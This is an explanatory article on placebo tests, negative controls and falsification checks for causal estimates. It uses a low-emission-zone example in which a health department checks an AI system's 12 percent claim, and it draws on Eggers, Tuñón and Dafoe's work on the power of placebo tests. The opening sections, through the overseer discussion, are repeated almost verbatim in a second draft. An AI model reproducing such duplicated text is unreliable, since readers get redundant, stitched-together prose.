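# Placebo tests, negative controls and falsification checks on counterfactual estimates

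## Why counterfactual estimates can only be tested indirectly

A counterfactual estimate describes what would have happened without an intervention that took place, or with one that did not. Economists produce such estimates when they study how a higher minimum wage affected jobs, and epidemiologists when they study how a vaccine affected deaths. Nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome, so researchers test the method instead. They run the same analysis on a case where they already know the answer, usually because the intervention could have had no effect there, and check whether it gives that answer. Social scientists mostly call these checks placebo tests, while epidemiologists call them negative controls. The term "falsification test" covers both.

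### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians define two *potential outcomes* for each unit, such as a person, school or city. Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment, which here means any intervention, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then sits a test. Her score, Y(1), is observed, but the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme is not. Testing her later cannot recover it, because she has already been through the new programme. According to *Problem of causal inference*, a section of Van Buuren's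 statistics textbook, at least half of the information needed to calculate the effect is missing. An estimated effect therefore cannot be checked against the true effect in the way that a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather.

Holland allowed that causal knowledge is possible, but only under assumptions that nobody can test directly. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on will feel sure of both values, since the room was dark a second earlier. That confidence depends on assuming the room would have stayed dark, and it would disappear if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. Another approach is to estimate an average over many units instead of the effect on one, using some units to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0). A randomised experiment makes this credible, because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. Without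 randomisation, the assumptions needed are much stronger.

### Three ways of filling the gap

In an invented example, a city opens a low-emission zone in January 2024, charging older diesel vehicles to enter the centre. A year later, the city's health department receives an estimate from an AI system that the zone cut asthma admissions by 12 percent. Hospitals recorded 880 asthma admissions in 2024, which implies that there would have been 1,000 without the zone. Only the 880 is in the records, so the 1,000 has to be estimated by some method.

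A *difference-in-differences* analysis takes the missing change from a comparison group. Suppose the city's admissions went from 1,050 in 2023 to 880 in 2024, a fall of 170, while a nearby city without a zone went from 800 to 750, a fall of 50. The analyst assumes that the first city would also have seen a fall of 50 without its zone. That puts the missing number at 1,000 and the effect at 120 fewer admissions, or 12 percent. The two cities need not have the same level of asthma, only the same change, and this is the assumption of *parallel trends*. In slightly different symbols from those of Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, with E standing for an average, it reads:

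E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | treated] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | comparison]

The left side contains the treated group's Y(0) after the intervention, which nobody observed, so no dataset can confirm the equation. A famous application is Card and Krueger's study of fast-food jobs in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. They used neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison and measured employment in both states that February and November. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), which summarises the study in an appendix, adds that researchers often debate the parallel trends assumption but rarely validate it.

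Often no single city resembles the treated one closely enough, so Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, build the comparison from several. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of untreated units, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average reproduces the treated unit's outcomes and other characteristics before the intervention. For example, a mix of 60 percent of one city and 40 percent of another might closely match the treated city's asthma admissions up to 2023. The mix's admissions in 2024 then serve as the estimate of what the treated city's would have been without the intervention. Abadie and his co-authors applied the method to Proposition 99, California's large tobacco-control programme of 1988, and estimated that by 2000 annual cigarette sales per person were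 about 26 packs lower than they would have been without it.

The assumption here is that a mix that tracked the treated unit before the intervention would have kept tracking it afterwards without the intervention. Abadie and colleagues defend this assumption with a model in which a region's unmeasured traits can matter more in some years than in others, whereas difference-in-differences requires their influence to stay constant. In that model, under fairly standard conditions, a mix can match a long run of past outcomes only if it also approximately matches the unmeasured traits.

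The last method, the *adjusted comparison*, usually uses data on individuals. The analyst compares people who had an exposure with people who did not, after using statistics to remove measured differences between the groups. For the low-emission zone, that could mean comparing residents inside the zone with residents outside it who have the same age, income and smoking habits. *Confounding* can bias the comparison, because a common cause of exposure and outcome creates an association between them. If damp housing worsens asthma and the damp flats are mostly outside the zone, living inside it will look protective even if the zone has no effect. The method therefore assumes that the analyst has measured every confounder and adjusted for it properly, an assumption known as no unmeasured confounding. *COSMOS-E*, a guidance paper on reviewing observational studies, notes that ordinary regression,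 propensity scores and inverse probability weighting all depend on this assumption, and that it is often unlikely to hold.

Confounding can be much larger than the effect under study. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) revisits a classic case in which a randomised experiment showed that a job-training programme raised earnings in 1978 by $1,794 on average. When the same trainees are compared with respondents to a general survey instead of the experiment's control group, the raw difference is minus $15,205 with one survey and minus $8,498 with another. The trainees would have earned far less than the survey respondents with or without training. An analyst with only the survey comparison would have to adjust for a gap several times larger than the training effect, and would have no experiment to check whether the adjustment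 had worked.

### Cases where the answer is known

The three assumptions all concern outcomes that nobody observed. When an effect is zero, however, Y(0) equals Y(1), which somebody has recorded. In the years before an intervention, the treated city had no zone yet, so its hospitals were recording Y(0) directly. In both situations the correct answer is known, so an analyst can run the *core analysis* (the analysis behind the estimate that someone wants to rely on) and see whether it errs.

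OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from a network of researchers who work with health records, calls such cases control hypotheses: "research questions where the answer is already known". *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) describes a check for an association that should be absent if the assumptions of the research design hold, but might appear if they fail in some relevant way. The answer is not always certain. A policy that nobody expected cannot have changed admissions two years before it began, but it is only very likely, not certain, that the policy had no effect on some unrelated illness.

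Marc Lipsitch and two co-authors popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010 (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). They were inspired by laboratory practice, where experimenters often repeat a procedure without the key ingredient, and any reaction that still occurs must come from something else. The practice spread fast in political science. Eggers and colleagues found no article mentioning a "placebo test" in seven leading journals before 2009, and more than 50 in 2021 alone.

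For the invented zone, a health department could ask for the following.

| Check | What the analyst does | What a sound method should give |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo outcome | Repeats the analysis with emergency admissions for urinary infections in place of asthma | No effect, since exhaust fumes should have next to nothing to do with them |
| Placebo date | Pretends the zone opened in January 2022 and uses only data from before the real opening | No effect, since there was no zone |
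| Placebo city | Pretends that a similar city without a zone opened one in January 2024 | No effect, for the same reason |
| Pre-period check | Compares the method's predicted asthma admissions with the recorded ones for each year up to 2023 | A close match |

Broken bones would be a poor placebo outcome, because a zone that reduces traffic may also prevent collisions.

Suppose the calculation that gave a 12 percent fall in asthma admissions also gives a 12 percent fall in admissions for urinary infections. The zone is a poor explanation for the fall in urinary infections, which makes it a doubtful explanation for the fall in asthma. The department should look for something that reduced admissions of every kind, such as a ward closure or a shrinking population. If the fall in urinary infections is close to zero, the asthma estimate has passed a test it could have failed. How strongly this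 supports the estimate depends on whether the placebo analysis would have shared its bias, if it has any.

### Checks that look similar

Published studies include other supporting analyses that readers can easily mistake for falsification tests. One is the *robustness check*, which repeats the core analysis with different modelling choices to see whether the conclusion changes. In the example, the analyst assumed that admissions in both cities would have changed by the same number. Assuming the same percentage change instead gives a missing number of about 984 and a cut of about 11 percent. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but neither can be checked against the true value. A ward closure in the treated city would distort both, so a robust estimate can still be wrong.

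A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The estimate of 120 fewer admissions would disappear if admissions in the city were going to fall by 170 anyway, for example because of a new asthma clinic. The department then knows how large an effect another cause would need to have to explain away the estimate, but not whether a clinic opened.

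A second team that replicates the study using the same records will catch a coding error, but if the parallel trends assumption fails, both teams will get the same wrong estimate. Records from another city with a zone are better evidence, but they may have the same bias.

A falsification test differs from all of these because its expected result comes from outside the analysis. Terminology varies between fields. Eggers and colleagues list placebo tests, robustness checks and sensitivity analyses as separate tools, whereas Bots and colleagues describe the use of negative controls to detect bias as a sensitivity analysis.

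### An overseer who cannot redo the work

The health department in the example is an *overseer*, the person or system that must decide whether to rely on an AI's claim. It may employ nobody who could rebuild the analysis. People usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, but here the correct answer is missing. Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* about AI agents that gather data for such studies. Chou and colleagues at Netflix draw the same conclusion about their own tool, and rely instead on making each step easy for a human expert to inspect.

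## Why counterfactual estimates can only be tested indirectly

A counterfactual estimate is a claim about the outcome that would have occurred with an intervention that was not made, or without one that was. Economists use such estimates to study how a higher minimum wage affected jobs, and epidemiologists use them to study how a vaccine affected deaths. Nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome, so researchers test the method instead. They run the same analysis on a case where they already know the answer, usually because the intervention could have had no effect there, and check whether it gives that answer. Social scientists mostly call these checks placebo tests, and epidemiologists call them negative controls. The term "falsification test" covers both.

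### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians define two *potential outcomes* for each unit (a person, a school, a city). Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment, which here means any intervention, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0).

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" that nobody can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then sits a test. We observe her score, Y(1), but not the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme. No later test can recover that score, because she has already been through the new programme. Van Buuren, in the textbook section *Problem of causal inference*, estimates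 that half or more of the information needed to calculate the effect is missing. An estimated effect therefore can't be checked against an observed value, as a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather.

Holland's argument leaves two ways to gain causal knowledge. The first is to assume what would have happened to a single unit otherwise. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on will feel sure of both Y(1), the outcome with the flick, and Y(0), the outcome without it, because the room was dark a second earlier. That confidence depends on assuming the room would have stayed dark, and the person would lose it if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. The second is to estimate an average over many units, using some to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0). A randomised experiment makes this credible because chance alone decides who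 gets the treatment. Both approaches rely on assumptions that, as Holland argued, nobody can test directly, and the assumptions needed are considerably stronger without randomisation.

### Three ways of filling the gap

In an invented example, a city opens a low-emission zone in January 2024, charging older diesel vehicles to enter the centre. A year later, an AI system reports to the city's health department that the zone cut asthma admissions by 12 percent. The hospitals recorded 880 asthma admissions in 2024, so the claim implies that there would have been 1,000 without the zone. That second figure isn't in any hospital's records and has to be estimated.

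A *difference-in-differences* analysis takes the missing change from a comparison group. Suppose the city's admissions went from 1,050 in 2023 to 880 in 2024, a fall of 170, while a nearby city without a zone went from 800 to 750, a fall of 50. The analyst assumes that the first city would also have seen a fall of 50 without its zone. That puts the missing number at 1,000 and the effect at 120 fewer admissions, or 12 percent. The two cities need not have the same level of asthma, only the same change, and this is the assumption of *parallel trends*. In slightly different symbols from those of Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, with E standing for an average, it reads:

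E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | treated] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | comparison]

The left side contains the treated group's Y(0) after the intervention, which nobody observed, so no dataset can confirm the equation. A famous application is Card and Krueger's study of fast-food jobs in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. They compared employment there with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania in February and November of that year. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), which summarises the study in an appendix, says that researchers often debate the parallel trends assumption but rarely validate it.

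Often no single city resembles the treated one closely enough, so *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) combines several. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of untreated units, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average reproduces the treated unit's outcomes and other characteristics before the intervention. A mix of 60 percent of one city and 40 percent of another might closely follow the treated city's asthma admissions up to 2023, and the mix's 2024 figure then serves as the missing number. The paper applies the method to Proposition 99, California's large tobacco-control programme of 1988, and estimates that by 2000 annual cigarette sales per person were about 26 packs lower than they would have been without it.

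The assumption here is that a mix that tracked the treated unit before the intervention would have kept tracking it afterwards. Abadie and colleagues defend this assumption with a model in which a region's unmeasured traits can matter more in some years than in others, whereas difference-in-differences requires their influence to stay constant. In that model, under fairly standard conditions, a mix can match a long run of past outcomes only if it also roughly matches the unmeasured traits.

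The *adjusted comparison* usually compares individual people who had an exposure with those who did not, after using statistics to remove measured differences between the groups. For the low-emission zone, that could mean comparing residents inside the zone with residents outside it who have the same age, income and smoking habits. The result can be misleading because of *confounding*, where a common cause of exposure and outcome creates an association between them even if the exposure does nothing. If damp housing worsens asthma, and the damp flats are mostly outside the zone, living inside it will look protective even if the zone has no effect on asthma. The method therefore assumes that the analyst has measured every confounder and adjusted for it properly, which is known as assuming no unmeasured confounding. *COSMOS-E* (2019), a guidance paper on reviewing observational studies, notes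 that ordinary regression, propensity scores and inverse probability weighting all depend on this assumption, and that it is often unlikely to hold.

Confounding can be much larger than the effect under study. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) revisits a classic case in which a randomised experiment showed that a job-training programme raised earnings in 1978 by $1,794 on average. Comparing the same trainees with respondents to a general survey, instead of with the experiment's control group, gives a raw difference of minus $15,205 with one survey and minus $8,498 with another, because the trainees would have earned far less than the respondents with or without training. An analyst who had only the survey data would need to remove a gap several times the size of the effect, with no experiment to show whether the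 adjustment had worked.

### Cases where the answer is known

All these assumptions concern outcomes that nobody saw. But when an effect is zero, Y(0) equals Y(1), so the recorded Y(1) supplies the missing outcome. In the years before an intervention, the treated city had no zone yet, so its hospitals were recording Y(0) directly. In both situations the correct answer is known, so an analyst can run the *core analysis* (the analysis behind the estimate that someone wants to rely on) and see whether it errs.

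OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from a network of health-records researchers, defines control hypotheses as "research questions where the answer is already known". *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) describes a check for an association that should be absent if the research design's assumptions hold, but might appear if they fail in some relevant way. The answer is not always certain. A policy that nobody expected cannot have changed admissions two years before it began, but it is only very likely that the policy had no effect on an unrelated illness.

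According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology with *Negative Controls* (2010), inspired by laboratory practice. Experimenters often repeat a procedure without its key ingredient, and any reaction that still occurs must come from something else. The practice spread fast in political science. Eggers and colleagues found no article mentioning a "placebo test" in seven leading journals before 2009, and more than 50 in 2021 alone.

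For the invented zone, a health department could ask for the following.

| Check | What the analyst does | What a sound method should give |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo outcome | Repeats the analysis with emergency admissions for urinary infections in place of asthma | No effect, since exhaust fumes should have next to nothing to do with them |
| Placebo date | Pretends the zone opened in January 2022 and uses only data from before the real opening | No effect, since there was no zone |
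| Placebo city | Pretends that a similar city without a zone opened one in January 2024 | No effect, for the same reason |
| Pre-period check | Compares the method's predicted asthma admissions with the recorded ones for each year up to 2023 | A close match |

Broken bones would be a poor placebo outcome, because a zone that reduces traffic may also prevent collisions.

Suppose the calculation that showed a 12 percent fall in asthma admissions also shows a 12 percent fall in admissions for urinary infections. The zone probably didn't cause the fall in urinary infections, which casts doubt on whether it caused the fall in asthma. The department should look for something that reduced admissions of every kind, such as a ward closure or a shrinking population. If the change in urinary infections is close to zero, the claim about asthma has passed a test it could have failed. The strength of that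 evidence depends on whether the placebo analysis would have shared any bias in the asthma estimate.

### Checks that look similar

Published studies also include other supporting analyses that can be mistaken for falsification tests. One is the *robustness check*, which repeats the core analysis with different modelling choices to see whether the conclusion changes. In the example, the analyst assumed that admissions in both cities would have changed by the same number. If the analyst had assumed the same percentage change instead, the missing number would be about 984 and the effect a cut of about 11 percent. The closeness of the two estimates is reassuring, but both could still be wrong, because neither can be checked against a known answer and a ward closure in the treated city would distort both.

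A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how false an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The estimate of 120 fewer admissions would drop to zero if admissions in the city would have fallen by 170 anyway, for example because of a new asthma clinic. The department then knows how large a rival explanation would have to be, but not whether there was a clinic.

*Replication* means repeating the study. A second team working from the same records will catch a coding error, but if the parallel trends assumption fails, both teams will get the same wrong estimate. Records from another city with a zone are better evidence, though the same bias may affect them too.

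Unlike all of these, a falsification test has an expected result that comes from outside the analysis. Terminology varies between fields. Eggers and colleagues list placebo tests, robustness checks and sensitivity analyses as separate tools, whereas Bots and colleagues call the use of negative controls to detect bias a sensitivity analysis.

### An overseer who cannot redo the work

The health department in the example is an *overseer*, the person or system that must decide whether to rely on an AI's claim. It may have no staff who could rebuild the analysis. Evaluators usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, but here the correct answer is missing. Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* about AI agents that gather data for such studies. Chou and colleagues, who built a causal-analysis agent at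 Netflix, have the same problem and respond by making each step easy for a human expert to inspect.

That helps only if there is an expert. Sawarni and colleagues gave a language model 174 causal questions with real datasets attached. It named the right kind of research design in 81 percent of cases but specified the whole design correctly in only 38 percent, so even when it chose the right kind of design, it got some detail wrong more than half the time. One such error is adjusting for a variable that the treatment has changed. They tested a single baseline model, and others may do better. Still, a layperson who saw "difference-in-differences" in the model's answer could not have told whether the rest of the design was correct. A falsification test requires less expertise. The department has to know that exhaust fumes do not cause urinary infections, but it can judge the result without understanding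 the regression.

The department's practical options depend on what the AI supplies. If it supplies data and code, the department, or a contractor with modest skills, can change the line that selects asthma and rerun the analysis. This tests the same procedure that produced the 12 percent estimate. *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark for causal analyses written by language models, likewise evaluates the executed workflow. The department can't rerun the analysis if the AI supplies only a judgment, in the form of a paragraph of reasoning that ends in "12 percent".

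The difference also shows up in accuracy. Chou and colleagues gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same analysis plan under several setups, using ten simulated datasets with known true effects. When the model had only a prompt and a small sample of the data, its answers were unrelated to the true effects. It recovered the true effects in nine of the ten datasets when it worked through the full Netflix notebook, where every step can be inspected. Ten datasets is a small sample, and the team was testing its own product, but the gap is too large for these limitations to explain.

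An overseer who has only a judgment can still ask the AI a *placebo question*, such as how much the zone changed admissions for urinary infections. But the AI can answer "not at all" from general medical knowledge, in which case the overseer learns nothing about how it arrived at 12 percent for asthma.

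## What makes a placebo test informative

A placebo test is informative only if a flawed analysis is more likely to fail it than a sound one. Eggers and colleagues build their theory of placebo tests on this point. A placebo question tests nothing if the AI would give the same answer whether its asthma estimate was right or wrong, and tests on real data can be useless for the same reason.

### Effect, bias and chance

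Eggers and colleagues split the core estimate into three parts:

δ̂ = δ + b + ε

Here δ̂ is the estimate, δ the true effect, b the bias and ε the sampling error. Sampling error is random and would average out over many repeats of the study on fresh data, but bias would not. A 12 percent fall in asthma admissions could be all effect, all bias from a ward closure, or a mixture, and the analyst sees only the total.

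The placebo analysis gives a second estimate, δ̂p = δp + bp + εp, which is informative about bias in the core estimate under two assumptions. The *no-effect assumption* is that the true effect in the placebo analysis is zero, so δp = 0. The *shared-bias assumption* is that the placebo analysis is biased if and only if the core analysis is, so bp = 0 exactly when b = 0. If both hold, a placebo estimate too far from zero to be due to chance is evidence that the core estimate is biased too.

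The shared-bias assumption can break in two directions. If something biases the placebo analysis alone, sound studies will fail the test. If something biases the core analysis alone, flawed studies will pass it. The two biases don't have to be equal, or even to have the same sign. Eggers and colleagues also need chance to behave similarly in both analyses, so that standard errors that are right in one are right in the other. (Some placebo tests look for wrong standard errors instead of bias, usually by counting false alarms over many placebos.)

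The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together because the analyst has to change enough to remove the effect but little enough to keep the bias. Rainfall would be a poor placebo outcome for the low-emission zone because neither the zone nor a ward closure affects it. Urinary infections are a better choice because the same hospitals admit the patients, so a ward closure could affect those admissions too.

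### What a pass is worth

A placebo test fails when the placebo estimate differs from zero by more than an ordinary significance test allows. The test's *size*, p0, is the probability that a sound analysis fails it, and its *power*, p1, is the probability that a flawed one does. Analysts choose the size, usually 0.05. The power depends on the flaw. For x failures in n independent tests, Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to obtain:

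Pr(sound | results) / Pr(flawed | results) = Pr(sound) / Pr(flawed) × [p0^x (1 − p0)^(n−x)] / [p1^x (1 − p1)^(n−x)]

The left side is the odds that the analysis is sound, given the results. The right side is the odds before the tests, multiplied by how many times more probable those results are if the analysis is sound than if it is flawed. For a single pass, the multiplier is (1 − p0)/(1 − p1). With size p0 = 0.05 and power p1 = 0.8, it is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so a reader who began at even odds should be about 83 percent confident in the analysis. With power 0.2, it is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and the same reader should be about 54 percent confident.

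| Power (size 0.05) | One pass multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies them by | Five passes | Four passes and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.75 | 0.06 | 2,418 | 32 |

A failure counts for more than a pass at every level of power in the table. The last column, for a study that passes four tests out of five, is less obvious. That record is decent if the tests are powerful. If they are weak, it should halve the reader's odds that the study is sound, because a flawed study passes many weak tests anyway and only the failure is very informative.

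The power of a placebo test depends on how large the bias would be relative to the standard error of the placebo estimate. Suppose the bias comes from a ward closure that would cut urinary infections by 12 percent. If the standard error is about 4 percentage points, the test has power of roughly 0.8. If it is 11 points, because the hospitals record few such admissions, the power is about 0.2, and a pass is very weak evidence that the bias is absent.

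A badly matched placebo also reduces power. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a method for detecting whether a language model has trained on benchmark questions. The analyst makes the placebo baseline by splitting a reference set along some surface feature. When that feature tracked the relevant difference only loosely, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450, while false alarms stayed at or below 5 percent. The paper calls this loss of power benign, since the method becomes "blind, not wrong". That is true for someone who acts only on failed tests, but a pass becomes much weaker evidence. It goes from being about 5.4 times as likely for a model that hasn't trained on the questions as for one that has, to about 1.7 times.

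The figure of 2,418 for five passes is suspect because it assumes that a flawed analysis that has passed one test is no more likely to pass the next. Suppose that one flaw in five is of the asthma-clinic kind, where something other than the zone reduced asthma but affected no other outcome. No placebo outcome would reveal such a flaw, so each test fails only at its usual 5 percent rate. The other flaws are general ones, such as ward closures, and each test catches them 98.75 percent of the time. Average power is still 0.8, and one pass still multiplies the odds that the analysis is sound by 4.75. But five passes multiply those odds by only 5, and so do fifty, because the passes have already ruled out nearly every flaw that these tests can detect. A test that could detect a new clinic would add much more than a sixth placebo outcome.

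The odds of a flaw before the test also matter. Eggers and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who assigns treatment by coin flip and finds the two groups somewhat unbalanced. A weighted coin would explain the imbalance better than a fair one, but weighting a coin is apparently impossible, so the sensible conclusion is still that the imbalance arose by chance. They treat the formula as a guide to reasoning and don't expect readers to compute it, since nobody can state the test's power without first specifying the flaw.

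### Three ways to build a test

An analyst can build a placebo test by changing the outcome, the treatment or the population. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in their *Supporting Information for "Placebo Tests for Causal Inference"*, list 110 tests from four political science journals. Of these tests, 64 change the outcome, 34 the treatment and 12 the population. The proportions are rough because the list includes only a sample of the simplest kinds.

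One study in the list used all three. Peisakhin and Rozenas (*Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, 2018) asked whether Russian television changed votes in Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. Russian analogue signals cross the border, and the terrain gives some settlements good reception while their neighbours get none. They compared precincts in the same district at similar distances from Russia and found more votes for pro-Russian parties where reception of Russian news was better. The worry is that broadcasters had put their transmitters near people who already sympathised with Russia.

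Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced votes with placebo outcomes measured before the treatment, such as the percentage of Russian speakers in each precinct. Better reception in 2014 cannot have changed a figure recorded earlier, so the no-effect assumption is safe. The shared-bias assumption holds almost automatically, because a large Russian-speaking population is one of the confounders that a critic would suspect. But the test is narrow, because precincts could match on language and still differ in cultural ties that nobody measured.

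Placebo outcomes recorded after the treatment need more justification, because the treatment could have affected them. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce studied whether the availability of assault weapons in neighbouring US states raised gun killings in Mexican border towns, and used accidents, suicides and killings without guns as placebo outcomes. If a general rise in disorder explained their result, those deaths should have risen too. But easier access to guns could itself affect suicides, so a sound study might fail the placebo test.

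For a placebo treatment, Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced the news signal with the signal for Russian sports and entertainment channels, which came from different transmitters. Precincts with better sports reception were no more pro-Russian. The test relies on the assumption that sports broadcasts don't affect votes, although researchers have found political effects of sport elsewhere. It also relies on broadcasters having chosen sites for both kinds of transmitter in similar ways. If politics had influenced only where they placed the sports transmitters, the placebo analysis would have a bias that the core analysis lacks.

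A placebo treatment test can also mislead when the placebo treatment is correlated with the real one. A precinct on a hilltop, for example, may get good reception of both news and sport. If the news does change votes, sports reception will then be correlated with pro-Russian voting even though nothing is wrong with the study. The analyst should therefore compare precincts with equal news reception, as Peisakhin and Rozenas did. Several of the studies that Eggers and colleagues surveyed omitted this step.

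That adjustment also lets the test detect a confounder that does not influence the placebo treatment. Suppose broadcasters placed news transmitters partly for convenience and partly to reach sympathisers, but placed sports transmitters for convenience alone. If two precincts have equally good news reception but only one also gets sport, convenience probably explains the news signal in that precinct, while sympathy is the likelier explanation in the other. Among precincts with equal news reception, poor sports reception will therefore go along with pro-Russian votes, and the test can fail as it should. Eggers and colleagues believe that nobody had noticed this property before.

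Peisakhin and Rozenas used a survey to test a placebo population. Their core analysis used signal quality to isolate differences in viewing that didn't come from viewers' own tastes. They repeated it among Ukrainians with satellite television, who don't depend on the terrestrial signal, and found no relation between signal quality and support for Russia. The test assumes that signal quality has no effect on this group, which would be false if satellite owners sought out whatever their neighbours were watching. Eggers and colleagues have more doubts about the assumption that the placebo and core analyses share the same bias. Satellite owners may be richer and more likely to move house, which could introduce confounding that other viewers don't have, or could weaken the tie between where people live and how they vote, so that the test misses a real problem. A small group of satellite owners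 would reduce the test's power further.

### Failures that indict the placebo

When a placebo test fails, the study's author usually blames the placebo, and is sometimes right. Chaudoin (2014) looked at US tariffs on goods that American firms accused foreigners of dumping. He asked whether US domestic conditions, such as unemployment or an approaching election, affected the chance that the targeted country would start a dispute at the World Trade Organization. His placebo outcome was the United States removing the tariff of its own accord. A tariff that has already been removed cannot lead to a dispute, so whatever makes one outcome more common tends to make the other rarer. A sound study could therefore fail this test, because the placebo analysis keeps the original effect with its sign reversed, as Eggers and colleagues point out.

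Doubts about a placebo weaken the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass. Suppose there is a one in five chance that sports broadcasts sway votes strongly enough to make a sound study fail 80 percent of the time. The real size of the test is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.2 instead of 0.05. If the power stays at 0.8, a failure now divides the odds that the study is sound by 4 instead of 16, while a pass still multiplies them by 4 instead of 4.75. An imperfect placebo is therefore a fair defence against one failure, but a weaker one when tests with unrelated imperfections also fail. If the sports test and the satellite test had both failed, a defender would have needed to argue both that sport changes votes and that satellite owners are unusual.

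### Passes that cost nothing

Other tests are easy to pass because they don't examine anything a critic doubts. The standard example comes from *regression discontinuity* designs, which compare cases just above and just below a threshold that decides who gets the treatment. In one such study, Brollo and Nannicini examined whether Brazilian municipalities received more infrastructure money from the central government when the mayor was politically aligned with the president. They compared municipalities where an aligned candidate barely won with those where one barely lost. The design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have received similar sums.

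Many such studies, including this one, repeat the analysis at fake cutoffs. The analyst pretends that the threshold lies somewhere else, say at a ten-point victory, and checks that the outcome doesn't jump there. It rarely does, but nobody expected money to jump at an arbitrary margin of victory. The plausible problems are at the real threshold, where a party might manipulate a close count or some other rule might also take effect. Neither would produce a jump at ten points, so a flawed study passes as easily as a sound one and the multiplier is close to 1. Eggers and colleagues see one good use for fake cutoffs. An analyst can try a great many of them and count how often the estimation procedure reports a jump that isn't there. A better test for manipulation is to check, at the real threshold, whether bare winners and bare losers already differed before the election.

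### Testing for a bias or removing it

Peisakhin and Rozenas knew the percentage of Russian speakers in each precinct, so why didn't they adjust for it? Eggers and colleagues think this question arises for most placebo tests. A variable that can reveal a bias can often help remove it.

They give two reasons for sometimes leaving a variable out of the adjustment. First, an analyst who adjusts for every available variable has none left to check whether the adjustment was sufficient. Second, some variables can reveal a confounder but not help remove it, because they share a cause with the treatment but don't influence the outcome. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) uses funding pitches to show what adjustment can miss. Its placebo treatment is the style of a pitch that the funder never saw, which cannot have affected the funding. Biased selection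 of pitches still produced an apparent effect. Adjusting for a measured characteristic removed that effect when selection depended on the characteristic, but not when it depended on an unmeasured trait. Without the placebo test, an analyst who made the adjustment would have seen no difference between the two situations.

An analyst can also use a placebo population to subtract bias from an estimate. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2022) sets out the conditions, using the example of research on whether minimum wages and tax credits for low earners reduce deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. College graduates are the placebo group because few of them qualify. The estimate for everyone else minus the estimate for graduates is the true effect if the policies had no effect on graduates and bias is the same size in both groups. In one of the paper's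 simulations, where the true effect was 1, ordinary adjustment overestimated the effect by about 1.2. Subtraction was right on average when the statistical model was correct and too low by 0.36 when the model left out one term. The biases were equal by design in all the simulated data, but a real analyst would have to assume that they were equal.

Equal bias is a much stronger assumption than shared bias, and Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, show how to do without it. They let m stand for the bias in the core analysis divided by the bias in the placebo analysis. Leaving sampling error aside, this gives:

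δ = δ̂ − m × (δ̂p − δp)

The analyst knows δ̂ and δ̂p and has to argue for plausible values of m and δp. Suppose the asthma estimate is −12 percent and the placebo estimate for urinary infections is −4 percent. If the zone had no effect on urinary infections and the bias is equal in both estimates (m = 1), the effect on asthma is −8 percent. If the bias in the asthma estimate is twice as large (m = 2), the effect is −4 percent, and it disappears only at m = 3. The department can then consider whether whatever reduced urinary infections could have reduced asthma three times as much. The formula also works when the zone affects the placebo outcome. If the zone cut urinary infections by 1 percent, only 3 of the 4 points are bias, and with m = 1 the effect on asthma is −9 percent.

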